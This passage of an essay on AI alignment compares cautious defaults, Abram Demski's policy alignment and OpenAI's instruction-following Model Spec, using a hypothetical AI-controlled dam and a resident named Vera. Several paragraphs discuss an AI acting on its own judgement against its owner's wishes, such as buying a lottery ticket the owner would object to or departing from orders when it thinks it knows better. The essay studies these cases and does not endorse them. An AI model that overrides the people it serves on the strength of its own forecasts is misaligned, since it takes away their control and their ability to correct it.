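Cautious methods usually need a safe action to fall back on. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the starting position as the reference point, a robot that was very unsure tended to stay where it was, which is harmless in a landscape of paths and lava. The dam system has no equivalent safe action, because if it leaves the gates shut, the river runs low, and that is another AI-controlled event with its own unknown $f$.

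The release may not even stay low. If 30 million cubic metres flow into the reservoir each week and it has room for 60 million, water will pour over the top after two weeks. A system that did nothing because it was unsure would have made a very small release followed by a large, uncontrolled one.

The engineer could define "doing nothing" as shutting the gates, leaving them as they are, repeating last year's releases, or letting through whatever the river would carry without a dam. These defaults have different effects, and calling one of them neutral amounts to setting its $f$ to zero. Residents may find it easier to agree on a default than on a whole schedule, and they can do so before an emergency. Their agreement would be evidence about what they want, which the engineer can't get just by labeling an option the default.

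### Acting on the person's own beliefs

The approaches so far try to serve the person's values using the system's knowledge of the world. In *Policy Alignment*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski argues that a helper should instead do what the person would want it to do, judged by the person's own beliefs and values together. It would choose the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_s P_H(s\,|\,a)\,U_H(s),$$

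where $P_H$ and $U_H$ are the person's probabilities and utilities for each possible state of the world $s$.

Demski's reason is that the system can't separate a person's probabilities from their utilities using choices alone. It doesn't have to, because the sum ranks the system's actions the same way for every pair of probabilities and utilities that leads to the same preferences.

The system still has to learn how the person ranks the system's actions, which Vera's planting doesn't show. The proposal removes one ambiguity but doesn't help identify $f(a)$. It does make answers easier to use. If Vera says she would install a program that makes small releases, the system can accept her answer without separating her preferences from her predictions.

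The main drawback is that the system also acts on Vera's mistaken beliefs. Suppose a large release would benefit her by 60 euros, but she thinks it has a 50 percent chance of flooding her cellar, which would cost her 200. By her beliefs, the release would leave her 40 euros worse off on average. If the system knows that a new wall has cut the chance to 10 percent, it can calculate that she would be 40 euros better off on average.

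A commenter on the essay similarly argued that if an AI system knows the winning lottery numbers, it should surely buy the ticket, even if its owner, who doesn't know this, would object. Demski answered that it depends on whether the owner trusts the system's judgement about lottery tickets. An owner who does would approve of a general policy of buying when the system is sure, but one with good reason to distrust it would not want it to act on that judgement. Likewise, if Vera trusts the system's flood forecasts, she would want it to make the large release whenever it forecast a low risk, and it could do so without first correcting her.

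This protects her if she is right to doubt the system, but leaves her worse off if her distrust is mistaken. Demski also concedes that people's beliefs may be incoherent, in which case the system would have to decide which ones to count, and that a complete policy may be too big for anyone to understand. Vera can judge a rule like "small releases unless the forecast is dry", but not a program with a million lines.

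### Following instructions

A system could also follow instructions instead of acting on inferred preferences. OpenAI's *Our Approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one that its models should pursue autonomously. The models should follow a chain of command, made up of the company's published rules and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. If they obeyed only the instructions that OpenAI thought good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for everyone who used them.

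In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced new rules under which models should use more judgement where instructions don't cover a situation, within the limits of human intent and oversight. In these rules, OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked and encourage them to reconsider, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

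At the dam, this has a clear advantage because the system can act on Vera's instruction without estimating $f$. If the system will carry out whatever she says, she now controls the release, and "make a small release" is a real choice between releases.

But an instruction covers only what the person thinks to mention. Vera's instruction doesn't cover how fast the gates should open, at what hour, or whether the water should come from the warm surface of the reservoir or the cold bottom. The system decides each of these, and her planting may be as poor a guide to her preferences about them as it was to her preferences about the release. The system can ask her about one or two, but not about everything it affects.

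An AI that fills the gaps by inference faces the original problem again, because it may act on a preference the person never had. Hadfield-Menell shows that a robot can do better than a person's own orders only if it sometimes departs from them, so a robot that obeys strictly wastes what it knows. But if its model of the person leaves out something they care about, it will go on making mistakes indefinitely.

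The person giving the instructions may also not be the one who lives with the results. According to Mowshowitz, the new rules let users override the principle of controlling and communicating side effects, a change he regrets even though its practical effect may be small. If the dam's operator is the user and tells the AI to maximise electricity, the AI learns what the operator wants. To the operator, the height of the river past Vera's and Karl's gardens is a side effect.
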